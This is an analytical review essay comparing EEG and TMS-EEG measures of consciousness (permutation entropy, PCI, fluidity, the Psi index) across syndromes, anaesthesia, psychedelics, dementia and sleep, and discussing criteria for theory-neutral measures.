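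| Person with early Alzheimer's disease | Poor memory and reasoning | Ordinary behaviour and report |

### Children whose EEG looks asleep when they are awake

In Angelman syndrome, the gene *UBE3A* is missing or underactive. Children with the syndrome have large delta waves (1–4 cycles per second) even when awake. Children with Dup15q syndrome have extra copies of the stretch of chromosome 15 that contains this gene. Their EEG has unusually strong beta activity (roughly 16–32 cycles per second), which can continue into sleep.

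Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness*, tested EEG metrics on recordings from 34 children with Angelman syndrome, 11 with Dup15q syndrome and 37 neurotypical children, whose development and EEG were normal. They compared each child's EEG during wakefulness and non-REM sleep, when dreaming is less common. The children with the two disorders had severe developmental delays, but tests on nearly all of them showed some ability to understand and communicate.

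The team compared two families of measures. The spectral family included the power of the signal in six frequency bands and the consistency of timing between pairs of electrodes. The complexity family included Lempel-Ziv complexity and permutation entropy, which uses only the order of readings. Researchers take three readings at a time and note which is lowest, which is in the middle and which is highest. There are six possible orders, and if p₁ to p₆ are the shares of triplets that have each one, then

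permutation entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₆ ln p₆) / ln 6

A signal that only rises has one order and scores 0. If three orders are equally common and the rest never occur, the score is ln 3/ln 6, or about 0.61, and if all six are equally common, it is 1. Doubling the height of every wave does not change the score, which is useful when studying children with unusually large waves.

The researchers trained a program to tell wakefulness from sleep in the children with Angelman syndrome, then tested it on the other two groups. The table gives the program's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) when it used the single-electrode measures that differed most between the two states.

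| Group | Complexity | Absolute power | Relative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelman syndrome | 1.000 | 0.738 | 0.836 |
| Neurotypical | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Dup15q syndrome | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.901 |

Complexity and power perform almost equally well in neurotypical children, but they differ in children with Angelman syndrome. The Angelman scores come from the same recordings the program was trained on, but the results were similar when the team held some recordings back for testing. The Dup15q differences in this table are not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 11 children.

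Measures of timing between electrodes did worse. After training on the Angelman recordings, the program had an AUC of 0.156 in neurotypical children. Given one waking and one sleeping recording, it would identify the sleeping one as awake about 84% of the time. The relationship it had learned from the Angelman recordings was reversed in neurotypical children. A doctor who applies a cut-off from healthy volunteers to a patient with a brain injury risks the same error.

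Complexity measures scored higher in all 18 comparisons in the main analysis, and significantly so in 12. They kept a clear advantage in Angelman syndrome when the team trained the program on neurotypical children instead. In a survey that Frohlich and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of consciousness researchers listed this kind of entropy measure among the three neural measures they trusted most.

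But some complexity measures did better than others. Only six individual measures had an AUC of at least 0.9 in all three groups, and Lempel-Ziv complexity was not one of them. Four were versions of permutation entropy, and two were versions of weighted symbolic mutual information, which measures how much the order of readings at one electrode reveals about the order at a distant one. Workspace theorists, including Stanislas Dehaene, helped develop the mutual information measure.

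When the program used spectral power in two of the slow bands, it rarely mistook a sleeping child for an awake one, but it more often mistook an awake child for a sleeping one. In a hospital, the second mistake would mean classifying conscious patients as unconscious.

Behaviour settles this disagreement, since a child with Angelman syndrome who imitates new actions and communicates by gesture is conscious whatever the EEG looks like, and supporters of IIT and GNWT can both accept that. The judgement about sleep is less secure, because people sometimes have experiences in non-REM sleep and most of the children were only napping. The study shows that the best measures do not merely follow slow waves, but it still compares wakefulness with sleep, so a measure of wakefulness would also have passed. Recordings from REM sleep, when people are asleep but often dreaming, would have helped, but the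 naps contained too little of it.

Frohlich and colleagues bring in theory when they say their results support IIT and the entropic brain hypothesis, which links the richness of experience to the entropy of brain activity. Permutation entropy at a single electrode does not measure integration, which IIT requires. The weaker assumption that the capacity for experience is related to the diversity of states a brain can generate explains the result equally well. According to *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity*, several theories are converging on this idea. Someone can accept it without accepting any of those theories in full.

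### Slow waves in minimally conscious patients

Slow waves can also mislead doctors about patients with brain injuries. *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index* (Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) compared spontaneous EEG with PCI in 39 minimally conscious patients and 39 healthy people. On visual inspection, the EEG was mildly abnormal in ten patients, moderately abnormal in 22 and severely abnormal in seven. All seven severe cases and about half of the moderate ones had more delta and less alpha power than any healthy participant, a pattern doctors see more often in the vegetative state.

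PCI was above the cut-off of 0.31 in all 39 patients and did not correlate significantly with delta or alpha power. It was 0.40 in the patient with the most delta power and 0.34 in the patient with the most alpha power.

Casarotto and colleagues suggest that the slow waves came from small areas around the injuries. Such waves are large and spread through the skull, so they can make the whole brain look slow. They mostly cancel out when researchers average the responses to the magnetic pulse, because they are not timed to it. Frohlich and colleagues give a similar explanation for Angelman syndrome. People can test this physiological explanation without agreeing on a theory of consciousness.

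The grounds for trusting PCI here are the signs of awareness that doctors saw at the bedside. Fifteen patients showed more evidence of following commands, which nearly everyone accepts as a sign of consciousness. The other 24 showed simpler behaviour, such as following an object with their eyes. A workspace theorist might doubt that this requires consciousness, and would then have to ask whether a high PCI in such a patient was a success or a false positive.

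The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because all the patients were minimally conscious, so a test that always gave a positive result would also have scored 39 out of 39. Ten of the 39 had a PCI of 0.34 or less, and a slightly higher cut-off would have missed them. The original sample of 40 included 28 patients from the 2016 validation study. Two minimally conscious patients in that study did not exceed the cut-off, and they do not seem to be among the 39. Several of the researchers, including Casarotto, hold shares in Intrinsic Powers, a spin-off of the University of Milan.

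The researchers had no cut-off for consciousness in the spontaneous EEG, and they describe severely abnormal recordings as inconclusive, so the EEG did not exactly contradict PCI either. A fair reading is that PCI classified patients whom ordinary EEG could not, and that the classification agreed with their behaviour.

### Complexity without the pulse

PCI requires bulky equipment and trained staff, so researchers want to get the same information from spontaneous EEG. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues attempt this in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (*eLife*).

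The study began with a computer model of 84 brain regions. In each region, two equations describe the average firing rate and voltage of a large group of neurons, which can settle into either a quiet or an active state. Random noise pushes regions from one state to the other. The strengths of the connections between regions came from a scan of one healthy person's brain.

The model's main setting, global coupling, multiplies the strength of every connection. The regions behave almost independently when coupling is low and keep one another in a stable pattern when it is high. At a coupling of about 0.55, groups of regions become active together in cascades of different sizes, which form and dissolve unpredictably.

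To imitate PCI, the team briefly excited one region and measured the complexity of the whole network's activity over the next ten seconds. They divided this by the complexity of an identical simulation without the pulse. The ratio reached about five near a coupling of 0.55, and the pulse had little effect far from that value.

Spontaneous activity was also most changeable near 0.55. To measure this, the team calculated which regions rose and fell together in each short stretch of time, then compared every stretch with every other. They call the variance of these similarities fluidity. It is high when the network sometimes returns to an earlier pattern and sometimes moves to a very different one. If the same conditions produce both high fluidity and a complex response to a pulse, researchers might be able to measure fluidity instead of PCI.

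They then used recordings of 15 healthy volunteers from another group's earlier study. Five volunteers received propofol, five xenon and five ketamine, and all became unresponsive. On waking, those given propofol or xenon reported no experience, while all five given ketamine reported dreams.

Fluidity and the functional repertoire gave different results for ketamine. Fluidity grouped the ketamine recordings with wakefulness and, like PCI, perfectly separated the 10 recordings without reported experience from the 20 with it. The functional repertoire, which is the number of different sets of electrodes that became active together in bursts, was lower under anaesthesia than in wakefulness for every volunteer, including those who dreamed. The functional repertoire was therefore better at detecting anaesthesia, but fluidity was better at detecting consciousness, because the volunteers given ketamine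 had been dreaming. Lempel-Ziv complexity was less consistent, and in two of the five ketamine volunteers it was higher under the drug than in wakefulness.

Here, people's later reports decide between the metrics, and relying on them requires only the assumption that people can usually recognise and remember a vivid dream. However, a reported dream might have happened after the recording, while the drug was wearing off. The absence of a reported dream is also weaker evidence than a report of one, because people can forget their dreams. Forgetting matters for PCI too, because some of the recordings used to set its cut-off came from people under midazolam, a drug known for preventing new memories.

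The *eLife* editors called the evidence in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* convincing, but one reviewer thought that the simulated index relied on activity in a single region and so might miss relationships between regions. The research team replied that they stimulate one region at a time but measure the whole network. The other reviewer objected that the team had identified cascades by eye, so the team added a calculation. The reviewers also asked the team to describe the model more fully and indicate its best setting more clearly. Both were satisfied with the revision, though one still recommended publishing the code and data.

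The small human sample seems a bigger problem than any of these. The team tried four metrics on 15 people, only five of whom had received ketamine, so one metric might have matched the reports partly by luck. The model's responses also lasted ten seconds, whereas PCI uses the first 300 milliseconds. Fluidity needs to be tested on new volunteers, and then on patients with brain injuries.

### Does a higher score mean more consciousness?

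People who take lower doses of ketamine stay awake and can describe unusual experiences. They are clearly conscious, so metrics can disagree only about how conscious they are.

Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017) recorded the brain's magnetic fields after people took ketamine, LSD or psilocybin (*Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*). Spontaneous signal diversity was higher than in ordinary wakefulness for all three drugs, even after the team controlled for changes in the frequency spectrum. The rise was clearest in single-channel Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects variety over time rather than differences between brain areas.

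In *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020) gave ten volunteers low doses of ketamine and found that spontaneous signal diversity rose but PCI did not. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports no significant change in PCI with psilocybin either, although the average was slightly higher than with a placebo.

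Lempel-Ziv complexity is higher in the psychedelic state than in normal wakefulness, but PCI is the same in both. If both scores measure the level of consciousness, one of them must be wrong. PCI might have missed a small increase, since ten people are too few to rule one out, or it might stop rising once someone is fully awake. But the two scores could also measure different things. PCI might reflect the brain's capacity for experience, while Lempel-Ziv complexity might reflect how much the brain's spontaneous activity varies.

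Reports help less here than they do with anaesthesia. Schartner and colleagues found that signal diversity was related to some ratings of how intense the experience was, and *A unified model of ketamine's dissociative and psychedelic properties* notes that the relationship was strongest for ketamine. But a more intense experience need not be a more conscious one. A loud concert is more intense than reading at home, but few people would say the audience is more conscious than the reader.

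A supporter of the entropic brain hypothesis has a reason to prefer Lempel-Ziv complexity. Someone who thinks consciousness is all-or-nothing will say that neither metric measures an amount of consciousness. No weaker assumption that both people could accept seems able to settle the disagreement. Both metrics, however, clearly classify the psychedelic state as conscious.

### Low PCI in people with Alzheimer's disease

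PCI can also be low in people who are plainly conscious. In *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026) measured PCI-ST, the faster version of the index, in 28 people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease and 27 healthy controls. The average was 20.1 in the patients and 28.2 in the controls. The patients' scores were lower whether the team stimulated the motor cortex or a parietal area.

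*Alzheimer's patients show reduced neural integration during brain stimulation* (Petrova, 2026) reports that 70% of the patients and 29% of the healthy controls scored below the PCI-ST threshold that researchers use in studies of coma. Everyone in the study was awake and could take a cognitive test. Their behaviour is much better evidence of consciousness than PCI-ST, so the threshold was wrong for these people. Accepting this requires no theory, only the assumption that someone who can understand and answer questions is conscious.

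Age alone probably does not explain the low scores. *Assessing awareness in severe Alzheimer's disease* (Huntley, Bor and colleagues, 2023), a small study, also measured PCI-ST in six healthy older people. Five scored between 34.4 and 44.6, well above the average for Hagan's healthy controls, but the sixth scored 13.2. Differences in equipment, stimulation or data processing may matter. If so, each hospital would need to check a shared threshold on its own healthy volunteers before it could safely use it.

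It is less clear whether PCI-ST tracks cognitive ability. Petrova reports no strong relationship between PCI-ST and cognitive scores within either group. *Assessing Consciousness and its Cognitive Correlates in Alzheimer's Disease* (Hagan, Buss and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract on the same project, reported that people with higher PCI-ST had better cognition and less severe disease. If that analysis combined patients with healthy people, the correlation could just reflect the difference between the groups.

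The researchers offer an explanation in which the low PCI-ST scores are accurate. One of them, Andrew Budson, holds that consciousness developed as part of the memory system for events, and that dementias affecting the cortex are disorders of consciousness. On this view, the low scores may show that the patients' consciousness is reduced. In the 2026 paper, the researchers only speculate that changes in complexity may relate to the deterioration of "conscious processes" such as attention, working memory and memory for events. But a person may lose many of these functions and still feel pain or enjoy music as fully as anyone else, so inferring diminished experience from poor memory requires a theory like Budson's.

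Results from another disease make a simpler explanation more likely. In *Perturbational complexity index detects subclinical cortical changes in early multiple sclerosis*, Cecconi, Liuzzi and colleagues (2026) compared 25 people in the first three years of multiple sclerosis with 20 healthy people. The patients had very little disability, and standard measures of their response to the pulse were normal, but their PCI-ST was significantly lower. It was also related to the volume of their grey matter, white matter and thalamus. There is little reason to think these patients were less conscious. The index probably responds to damage in the networks that carry the pulse's effects, whether or not the damage affects experience.

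Both studies used PCI-ST, and the original index might behave differently. Until someone tests this, a low score is weaker evidence of unconsciousness in a patient who also has dementia or another disease that affects these networks.

### When nobody can report

In all these cases, researchers could use behaviour or report to decide between the metrics. A vegetative patient with slow waves and a high PCI offers neither, so the doctor needs another reason to trust one result over the other.

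One option is to wait and see whether the patient recovers. Ziemann and colleagues report that PCI-ST predicts recovery, and that patients with higher scores responded better to treatment with repeated magnetic pulses. But recovery is only partial evidence that a patient was conscious during the test, and a patient who was conscious may have died of an infection. Even if PCI predicts recovery better than EEG power does, preferring it as a measure of present consciousness requires assuming that being conscious already, and not just having healthier cortex, makes recovery more likely. That assumption is plausible and doesn't favour any theory of consciousness.

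Another option is to use one metric to judge the other. This is reasonable when physiology explains why one of them is likely to be wrong. Slow waves from a small injured area can make the whole EEG look slow, so a high PCI is a good reason to discount them. But a low PCI gives a doctor little reason to dismiss a patient's response to an instruction, since disease can lower PCI-ST in people who are fully awake and talking. Without such an explanation, using PCI to judge other metrics would only carry PCI's errors into them.

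Theory is hardest to avoid when behaviour, recovery and physiology all leave it unclear whether a patient is conscious. Huntley's three patients with severe Alzheimer's disease had PCI-ST scores between 16.5 and 22.7, close to a published threshold of about 21. The comparison is rough because the threshold came from recordings with 19 electrodes, while Huntley and colleagues used 63. Two of the patients also looked at pictures of faces. Their EEG seemed to show a response at about 200 milliseconds that usually accompanies conscious vision, but the later response that workspace theorists have emphasised seemed weaker than in healthy people.

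A supporter of recurrent processing theory could take the early response as a sign that the patients saw the faces, while a workspace theorist might take the weak late response as a sign that they did not. Experiments without report count against the second reading, because the P3b fails as a marker of experience in them. This evidence comes from healthy people and does not assume recurrent processing theory, but it only removes a reason to think that the patients saw nothing. Concluding that they did see the faces requires assuming that the early response never occurs without experience, which researchers still dispute. With two patients and no statistical test, the two responses may not really have differed.

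## What criteria should a neutral measure meet, and does a purpose-built index meet them?

If researchers agreed in advance on what a good measure must do, they could sometimes choose between conflicting metrics without choosing a theory. Nobody seems to have published a standard list of criteria for neutral neural measures. The existing lists mostly concern definitions or theories of consciousness, but many of their criteria also apply to measures. In December 2025, two researchers proposed an index they described as theory-neutral, and it is a good case to try these criteria on.

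### Criteria for definitions and theories

*Meta-criteria to formulate criteria of consciousness* (Kotchoubey, 2022), a commentary on IIT, suggests that researchers who cannot give a classical definition of consciousness can instead list necessary criteria for it, each of which should meet four "meta-criteria". Kotchoubey proposed these for definitions, so the table adapts them to measures.

| Meta-criterion | What it could require of a measure | A measure that would fail |
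|---|---|---|
| Phenomenological consensus | People agree that its target is part of being conscious. | A measure of visual imagery, since people with aphantasia are conscious without it |
| Empirical evidence | Recordings link it to consciousness. | Φ itself, which nobody can calculate for a brain |
| Domain specificity | It responds to consciousness, not to something that often accompanies it. | The P3b, which disappears when people see a picture but don't have to report it |
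| Non-circularity | The evidence for it does not assume that it works. | Any measure that researchers also used to decide who was conscious |

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, wrote a checklist for theories and applied it to 13 of them. Their first criterion is that a theory should explain cases that have both a conscious and an unconscious version. For example, an experimenter can mask a picture so that people see it on only half the trials, even though their brains process it on all of them. The rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is their own, doesn't qualify because the experience changes but the person is conscious throughout. A metric would fail this criterion if the only evidence for it were that it rises in the psychedelic state, because people are conscious both before and after taking the drug.

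Their next criterion is the unfolding argument. For any network with feedback, someone could in principle build a network without feedback that turns the same inputs into almost exactly the same outputs, so the two would give the same reports in every experiment. If a theory implies that only the network with feedback is conscious, no experiment based on reports could confirm that. A metric of feedback has a similar problem, because it would give the two networks different scores and their reports could not show which score was right. This hardly matters for patients, since every human cortex has feedback, but it would matter if someone used the metric on machines.

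Doerig and colleagues also point out that many theories imply that networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious. Lempel-Ziv complexity would fail this criterion too if it were used as a general measure, because a few neurons firing at random would score close to its maximum. Adding a minimum size would not help much, since a million neurons that all do the same thing behave like one neuron.

Finally, a theory should specify which systems other than ordinary human brains are conscious. One example is a person who lives a normal life with a greatly reduced brain volume. A metric that assumed a normally shaped brain might misclassify this person.

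### Criteria from recent work on testing

A newer criterion is that a neural measure of consciousness should not change when people merely become more cautious about saying "seen". Fahrenfort and colleagues argue that a measure that does change lacks construct validity (it does not measure what it is supposed to). *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'* (Sandberg and Overgaard, 2025) disputes part of the evidence, but the requirement seems sound and doesn't favour any theory.

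In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) proposes a rule for tests of theories as part of a revised Measure Centrality Index. Under this rule, a success supports a claim only if the matching failure would have counted against the same claim, and researchers must settle this before they know the result. The rule works equally well for measures. Suppose a team tests a metric on sleepers and would blame any failure on loose electrodes. A success would then show at most that the electrodes were working, and the team couldn't present it as evidence that the metric tracks consciousness.

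### Where the criteria conflict

A measure's neutrality conflicts with its ability to correct ordinary judgements about consciousness. A measure that always matched those judgements would be easy to accept without a theory, but doctors would never learn anything new from it. A measure that contradicted those judgements would need support from physiology or from a claim about what consciousness requires. The conflict is mild when rival theories share that claim.

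Non-circular empirical evidence for a measure is hard to get in the patients who most need one, because nobody can tell independently whether they are conscious.

The criteria about small networks and other systems are also hard to satisfy together. If "broadcasting" means any sharing of information, a tiny circuit can do it, but if it means a process in the human cortex, the theory doesn't cover octopuses. Doerig and colleagues suspect that theories with loosely defined mechanisms cannot avoid both problems. A measure such as PCI can avoid this dilemma more easily, because it can be useful in a hospital even if it applies only to humans.

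In *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness Using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability*, Ugail and Howard (2025) propose a theory-neutral index. They say that the field needs "theory-neutral" methods and, in the next sentence, that it needs "theoretically grounded" metrics. Both goals are reasonable, but they conflict because some theorists are likely to reject whatever idea explains why a metric works.

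### The three components

Ugail and Howard call their index Ψ (psi). It combines three numbers computed from spontaneous EEG.

Hierarchical integration, H, depends on how a signal's fluctuations grow over longer stretches of time. The researcher subtracts the signal's average from each reading and keeps a running total, then cuts this total into windows, fits a straight line to each window and measures the typical distance between the total and the line. If this distance grows in proportion to s^α, where s is the length of the window, α describes the signal's long-range correlation. When the window length quadruples, the distance doubles if α is 0.5, as it is for unrelated readings, and quadruples if α is 1.

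Ugail and Howard assume that consciousness goes with an intermediate α, so they convert it into a score that peaks at a chosen value, α₀:

H = exp(−(α − α₀)² / (2σ²))

Here σ sets how quickly the score falls on either side of the peak.

Organised complexity, D, is mainly about whether fast gamma waves (30–80 cycles per second) are strongest at a particular point in the slower theta wave (4–8 cycles per second). If I is the strength of this coupling and LZ is the signal's Lempel-Ziv complexity, then

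D = I · (1 + λ · LZ)

where λ sets how much the complexity counts.

Metastability, M, measures how much the synchrony between electrodes varies. Synchrony at each moment, R, ranges from 0, when the alpha waves (8–13 cycles per second) at the electrodes are spread evenly around the cycle, to 1, when they are all in step. M is the standard deviation of R over time. If R is 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, M is 0.3. If R stays at 0.8, M is 0.

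The researchers rescale each component so that the lowest value in the comparison becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then add them up:

Ψ = w_H · H + w_D · D + w_M · M

The weights sum to 1. Ugail and Howard say in the preprint that they chose the weights that best separated states of high and reduced consciousness, but they don't give the numbers. The values in their results table fit equal weights of one third. For simulated wakefulness, the rescaled components are 0.977, 0 and 1, which average to the reported 0.659.

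The preprint's published successor, *A three-component dynamical index of consciousness-related neural organisation*, appeared in July 2026. It weights its three components 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and Ugail and Howard say they chose these weights in advance. That is better practice, because weights chosen to separate the states would make the index look more accurate than it is when tested on the same data.

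Both versions include a table with one simulation of each of nine brain states. The underlying values are the same, except that D for the seizure changes from 0.028 to 0.

| Simulated state | α | D | M | Ψ, December 2025 | Ψ, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelic | 0.340 | 0.032 | 0.187 | 0.919 | 0.73 |
| Awake, resting | 0.386 | 0.027 | 0.242 | 0.659 | 0.91 |
| Awake, doing a task | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.220 | 0.677 | 0.91 |
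| Dreaming | 0.354 | 0.029 | 0.207 | 0.758 | 0.72 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.808 | 0.030 | 0.177 | 0.419 | 0.22 |
| Minimally conscious | 0.815 | 0.028 | 0.171 | 0.286 | 0.22 |
| Anaesthesia | 0.807 | 0.029 | 0.153 | 0.324 | 0.18 |
| Non-conscious | 1.375 | 0.029 | 0.112 | 0.271 | 0.18 |
| Seizure | 1.364 | 0.028, then 0 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.20 |

In the earlier version, the psychedelic state scores highest and dreaming scores higher than wakefulness. In the later version, wakefulness scores higher than both. The simulated signals did not change, so the new order comes from how the researchers rescaled and combined the components. Someone who thinks psychedelics heighten consciousness would prefer the first order, while someone who thinks they disrupt it might prefer the second.

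### What synthetic data can show

Ugail and Howard argue that validation should begin with artificial signals whose properties are known, because researchers can't observe consciousness directly. They made each signal from random noise, rhythms in five frequency bands and adjustable links between channels. The settings differed by state; for example, link strength was 0.60 in wakefulness, 0.10 in anaesthesia and 0 in the non-conscious state.

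They then ran each state 30 times. Ψ separated the 90 runs of the psychedelic state and the two waking states from the 60 runs of anaesthesia and the non-conscious state without overlap. They left the difficult cases of dreaming, sleep, seizures and the minimally conscious state out of this comparison.

The perfect separation provides almost no evidence about consciousness, because the researchers decided which artificial states to call conscious, gave them the properties they associate with consciousness, and then measured those properties. If Ψ had failed to separate the states, the researchers would naturally have concluded that the formula or the simulation needed work, not that conscious brains lack these properties. Under Chis-Ciure's rule, its success therefore can't show that conscious brains have them. The July article states that the synthetic tests show internal consistency and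 are not evidence that Ψ tracks phenomenal consciousness in real brains.

Synthetic data can still reveal faults in a formula, because the researchers know what they put in. The simulated seizure contained no theta–gamma coupling, but the formula at first counted the rise and fall of the seizure's bursts as coupling. Ugail and Howard added a rule that sets D to 0 when there is almost no gamma activity, and the average Ψ for seizures fell from about 0.38 to 0.10.

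The table of single simulations points to another fault. The researchers made theta–gamma coupling 80 times as strong in wakefulness as in anaesthesia, yet D is slightly lower in wakefulness. When they removed only the coupling from simulated wakefulness, the rescaled D fell from 0.69 to 0.06. So D can detect the coupling, but other differences between the states seem to hide it. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that D hardly varies across the states other than seizure.

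A simulation also has to resemble a real brain for its results to apply to one. In the simulations, α is about 0.39 in wakefulness and 0.81 in anaesthesia, and the researchers set the ideal value, α₀, at 0.35. But in real waking EEG, α is about 1.07. With the simulation's settings (σ = 0.12), a real waking brain would get an H of about 0.00000002, far below that of the simulated anaesthetised brain. The researchers therefore used a different formula for H in real people, which the simulations did not test.

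The simulations are also relevant to the criterion about small networks. Simulated wakefulness has an average Ψ of about 0.89, but nobody thinks that a few equations producing 16 channels of artificial EEG are conscious. So Ψ could at best measure consciousness in brains, although Ugail and Howard suggest that it might also apply to artificial systems.

Ugail and Howard (2026) tried a version of the index on GPT-2, an early language model, in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. They dropped D, weighted H and M equally and set the ideal α at 0.7, which they described as typical of wakefulness. The score was higher when the model worked through a reasoning problem than when it repeated a word. However, WNY Chamber's *No, AI isn't conscious* reports that in some of the team's tests a "consciousness-style" score rose after they damaged GPT-2, even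 though its writing got worse. Ugail concluded that "complexity is not the same thing as consciousness".

### From one sleeper to thirty

The preprint's only test on a real brain used one night's recording from one healthy person, with two pairs of electrodes. Ugail and Howard took 15 twelve-second stretches each from wakefulness, REM sleep and N2, a common stage of non-REM sleep. Ψ was highest in wakefulness, lower in REM and lowest in N2. Ugail and Howard found the same order in artificial EEG, but they had designed it to reproduce the rhythms of each stage, so the match is not independent support.

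The original recording was also made at 100 readings per second, which can capture frequencies only up to 50 cycles per second. The researchers converted it to 250 readings per second, but this can't restore the upper part of the gamma band that D is supposed to use. In the July article they kept the original rate and limited gamma to 45 cycles per second.

The article also has much more data, with 1,078 thirty-second stretches from 30 healthy adults. Ψ averaged 0.640 in wakefulness, 0.520 in N2 and 0.502 in REM. All 30 scored higher awake than in either kind of sleep. The next table compares Ψ with two simpler metrics, using AUC. An AUC above 0.5 means the first stage named usually scored higher, and one below 0.5 means the second did.

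| Comparison | Ψ | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Spectral slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness and N2 | 0.973 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
| Wakefulness and REM | 0.996 | 0.783 | 0.993 |
| N2 and REM | 0.584 | 0.274 | 0.317 |

Ψ's best result was separating REM sleep from wakefulness almost perfectly, but people often dream in REM, so Ψ may be tracking wakefulness rather than consciousness. Ψ also did not reliably distinguish N2 from REM, whereas the simpler metrics usually scored REM higher, as expected if they tracked experience. The preprint found that REM scored above N2 on Ψ, but this did not hold up in the larger sample. Ugail and Howard take no position on which order is correct, since a measure of alertness might be expected to put N2 higher.

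The separation of wakefulness from sleep also owes something to the new formula for H. For each person, the researchers set the ideal α at the median of that person's own waking values. They then subtracted points for any distance from it:

H = 1 − |α − α₀| / (the person's range of α), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose someone's typical α is 1.07 awake and 1.17 in N2, with a range of 0.18. H is then 1 awake and about 0.44 in N2. If the researchers had used the N2 value as the ideal instead, H would have been 1 in N2 and about 0.44 awake. The July article acknowledges that this design favours wakefulness.

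It doesn't explain the whole result, because D, which does not use this formula, also separated wakefulness from both kinds of sleep, with an AUC of 0.977 in each comparison. It is unclear why D did so well. The researchers could not reliably detect theta–gamma coupling in these recordings, and they note that sharp or irregular waves can look like coupling.

This way of setting α₀ is a serious obstacle for unresponsive patients, because the doctor would need a recording from a time when the patient was known to be conscious, and usually there isn't one. Setting α₀ from periods when a vegetative patient's eyes are open would make H high in those periods whether or not the patient was conscious. A fixed α₀ would avoid this, and Ugail and Howard recommend testing one on a separate group of people.

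### Is combining theories the same as being neutral?

Ugail and Howard defend the preprint's claim of neutrality by saying that Ψ does not settle which theory is correct or assume any view about the ultimate nature of experience. They claim only that it tracks features of brain activity that several theories associate with consciousness, not that it measures consciousness directly. A workspace theorist can see integration and metastability as supporting broadcasting. An IIT supporter can treat integration and complexity as stand-ins for irreducible cause-effect structure. Someone who thinks of the brain as a dynamical system can see metastability and cross-frequency coupling as ways of coordinating distant areas.

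This shows that Ψ is compatible with several theories, but supporters of those theories would have reason to object to its details. H is calculated separately for each electrode and then averaged, so it would stay the same if two halves of a brain stopped communicating but each kept its own rhythm. A supporter of IIT could hardly accept H as a measure of integration. In the July article, Ugail and Howard renamed it "scale-free temporal organisation", which is more accurate. D has a different problem, because much of the interest in theta–gamma coupling comes from research on memory, which a patient might lose while remaining conscious.

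Adding the components also requires a view about how they relate to consciousness. Ugail and Howard describe them as features "widely regarded as necessary" for conscious-level processing. If metastability is necessary, a brain without any should count as unconscious whatever its other scores. But with an M of 0 and the maximum scores for H and D, Ψ would be 0.75, about the same as the average for the simulated psychedelic state. Taking the lowest of the three scores would fit necessity better. A sum makes more sense if each feature is only partial evidence of consciousness.

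A measure can be neutral by relying only on what rival theories share. Ψ instead includes a component for each of several approaches, so anyone who uses it has to accept that every component matters. Someone who accepts only one approach may regard the other components as noise. The weights don't solve this, because they don't represent any particular quantity. In de Weerd's credence-based approach, a theory's weight is the probability that it is true, so people can say why they disagree about it. Ψ offers no comparable way to argue about whether metastability should have a weight of 0.25 or 0.35.

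*A construct-first approach to consciousness science* (2023) suggests another way to draw on several theories. Researchers would take the main idea of each theory, such as the global workspace or recurrent processing, and study how it relates to simpler neural processes. This keeps the ideas separate, so evidence can count against one without affecting the others. With a single total, a failure of one component can go unnoticed. In the sleep recordings, for example, M contributed between 39% and 50% of Ψ's value, but M alone distinguished wakefulness from sleep only slightly better than chance.

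Some people also reject an assumption that all three approaches share. Schleisman and Levin (2026), in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, question whether consciousness emerges from complex matter at all. No measure has to satisfy every critic, but even if the theories a researcher happens to combine all agree on an assumption, other people may not accept it.

In the July article, Ugail and Howard no longer call the index theory-neutral. They now describe it, more fairly, as "dynamical-systems-inspired" and acknowledge that their choice of components reflects that way of thinking about the brain, though they still say it isn't committed to any single theory of consciousness. The idea behind Ψ could even be theory-light in Birch's sense, if it is just that conscious brains combine coordination with flexibility. But that idea doesn't determine the best value of α,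 the choice of theta and gamma, or the weights, which only recordings from people can justify. A good next test would fix all of these in advance and compare volunteers who dreamed under ketamine with volunteers who reported no experience under propofol or xenon.

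## Can one measure fairly test rival theories?

Fixing the details of a test in advance makes it stricter, but the result may still matter much more to one theory than to another. In the Cogitate experiment, Ferrante and colleagues compared IIT with GNWT partly by measuring how accurately a program could classify the kind of picture a person was seeing from activity in different brain areas. This was an important test for GNWT, since anything a person sees should be in the workspace. The researchers treated it as a minor test for IIT, which concerns how a network affects itself rather than what an outsider can read from its activity. The same accuracy score could therefore count heavily against GNWT but only slightly against IIT.

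### Grading a measure by what its failure would cost

Chis-Ciure, Melloni and Northoff (2024), in *A measure centrality index for systematic empirical comparison of consciousness theories*, propose grading each measure separately for each theory. The grade depends on how much the theory would have to change if a prediction based on that measure failed:

- Orthogonal: the theory would not have to change at all.
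- Peripheral: its supporters would adjust a detail and keep its main principles.
- Mantle: they might have to revise it substantially, but the basic framework could survive.
- Core: they might need a new framework.

They tried the index on IIT, GNWT and the temporospatial theory of consciousness (TTC), which holds that consciousness depends on how the brain organises its activity over time and space.

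| Measure | IIT | GNWT | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation window | Peripheral at best | Peripheral at best | Core |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Mantle | Mantle | Mantle |
| Activity in a particular region | Mantle (back of the cortex) | Mantle, close to core (prefrontal cortex) | Peripheral at best |
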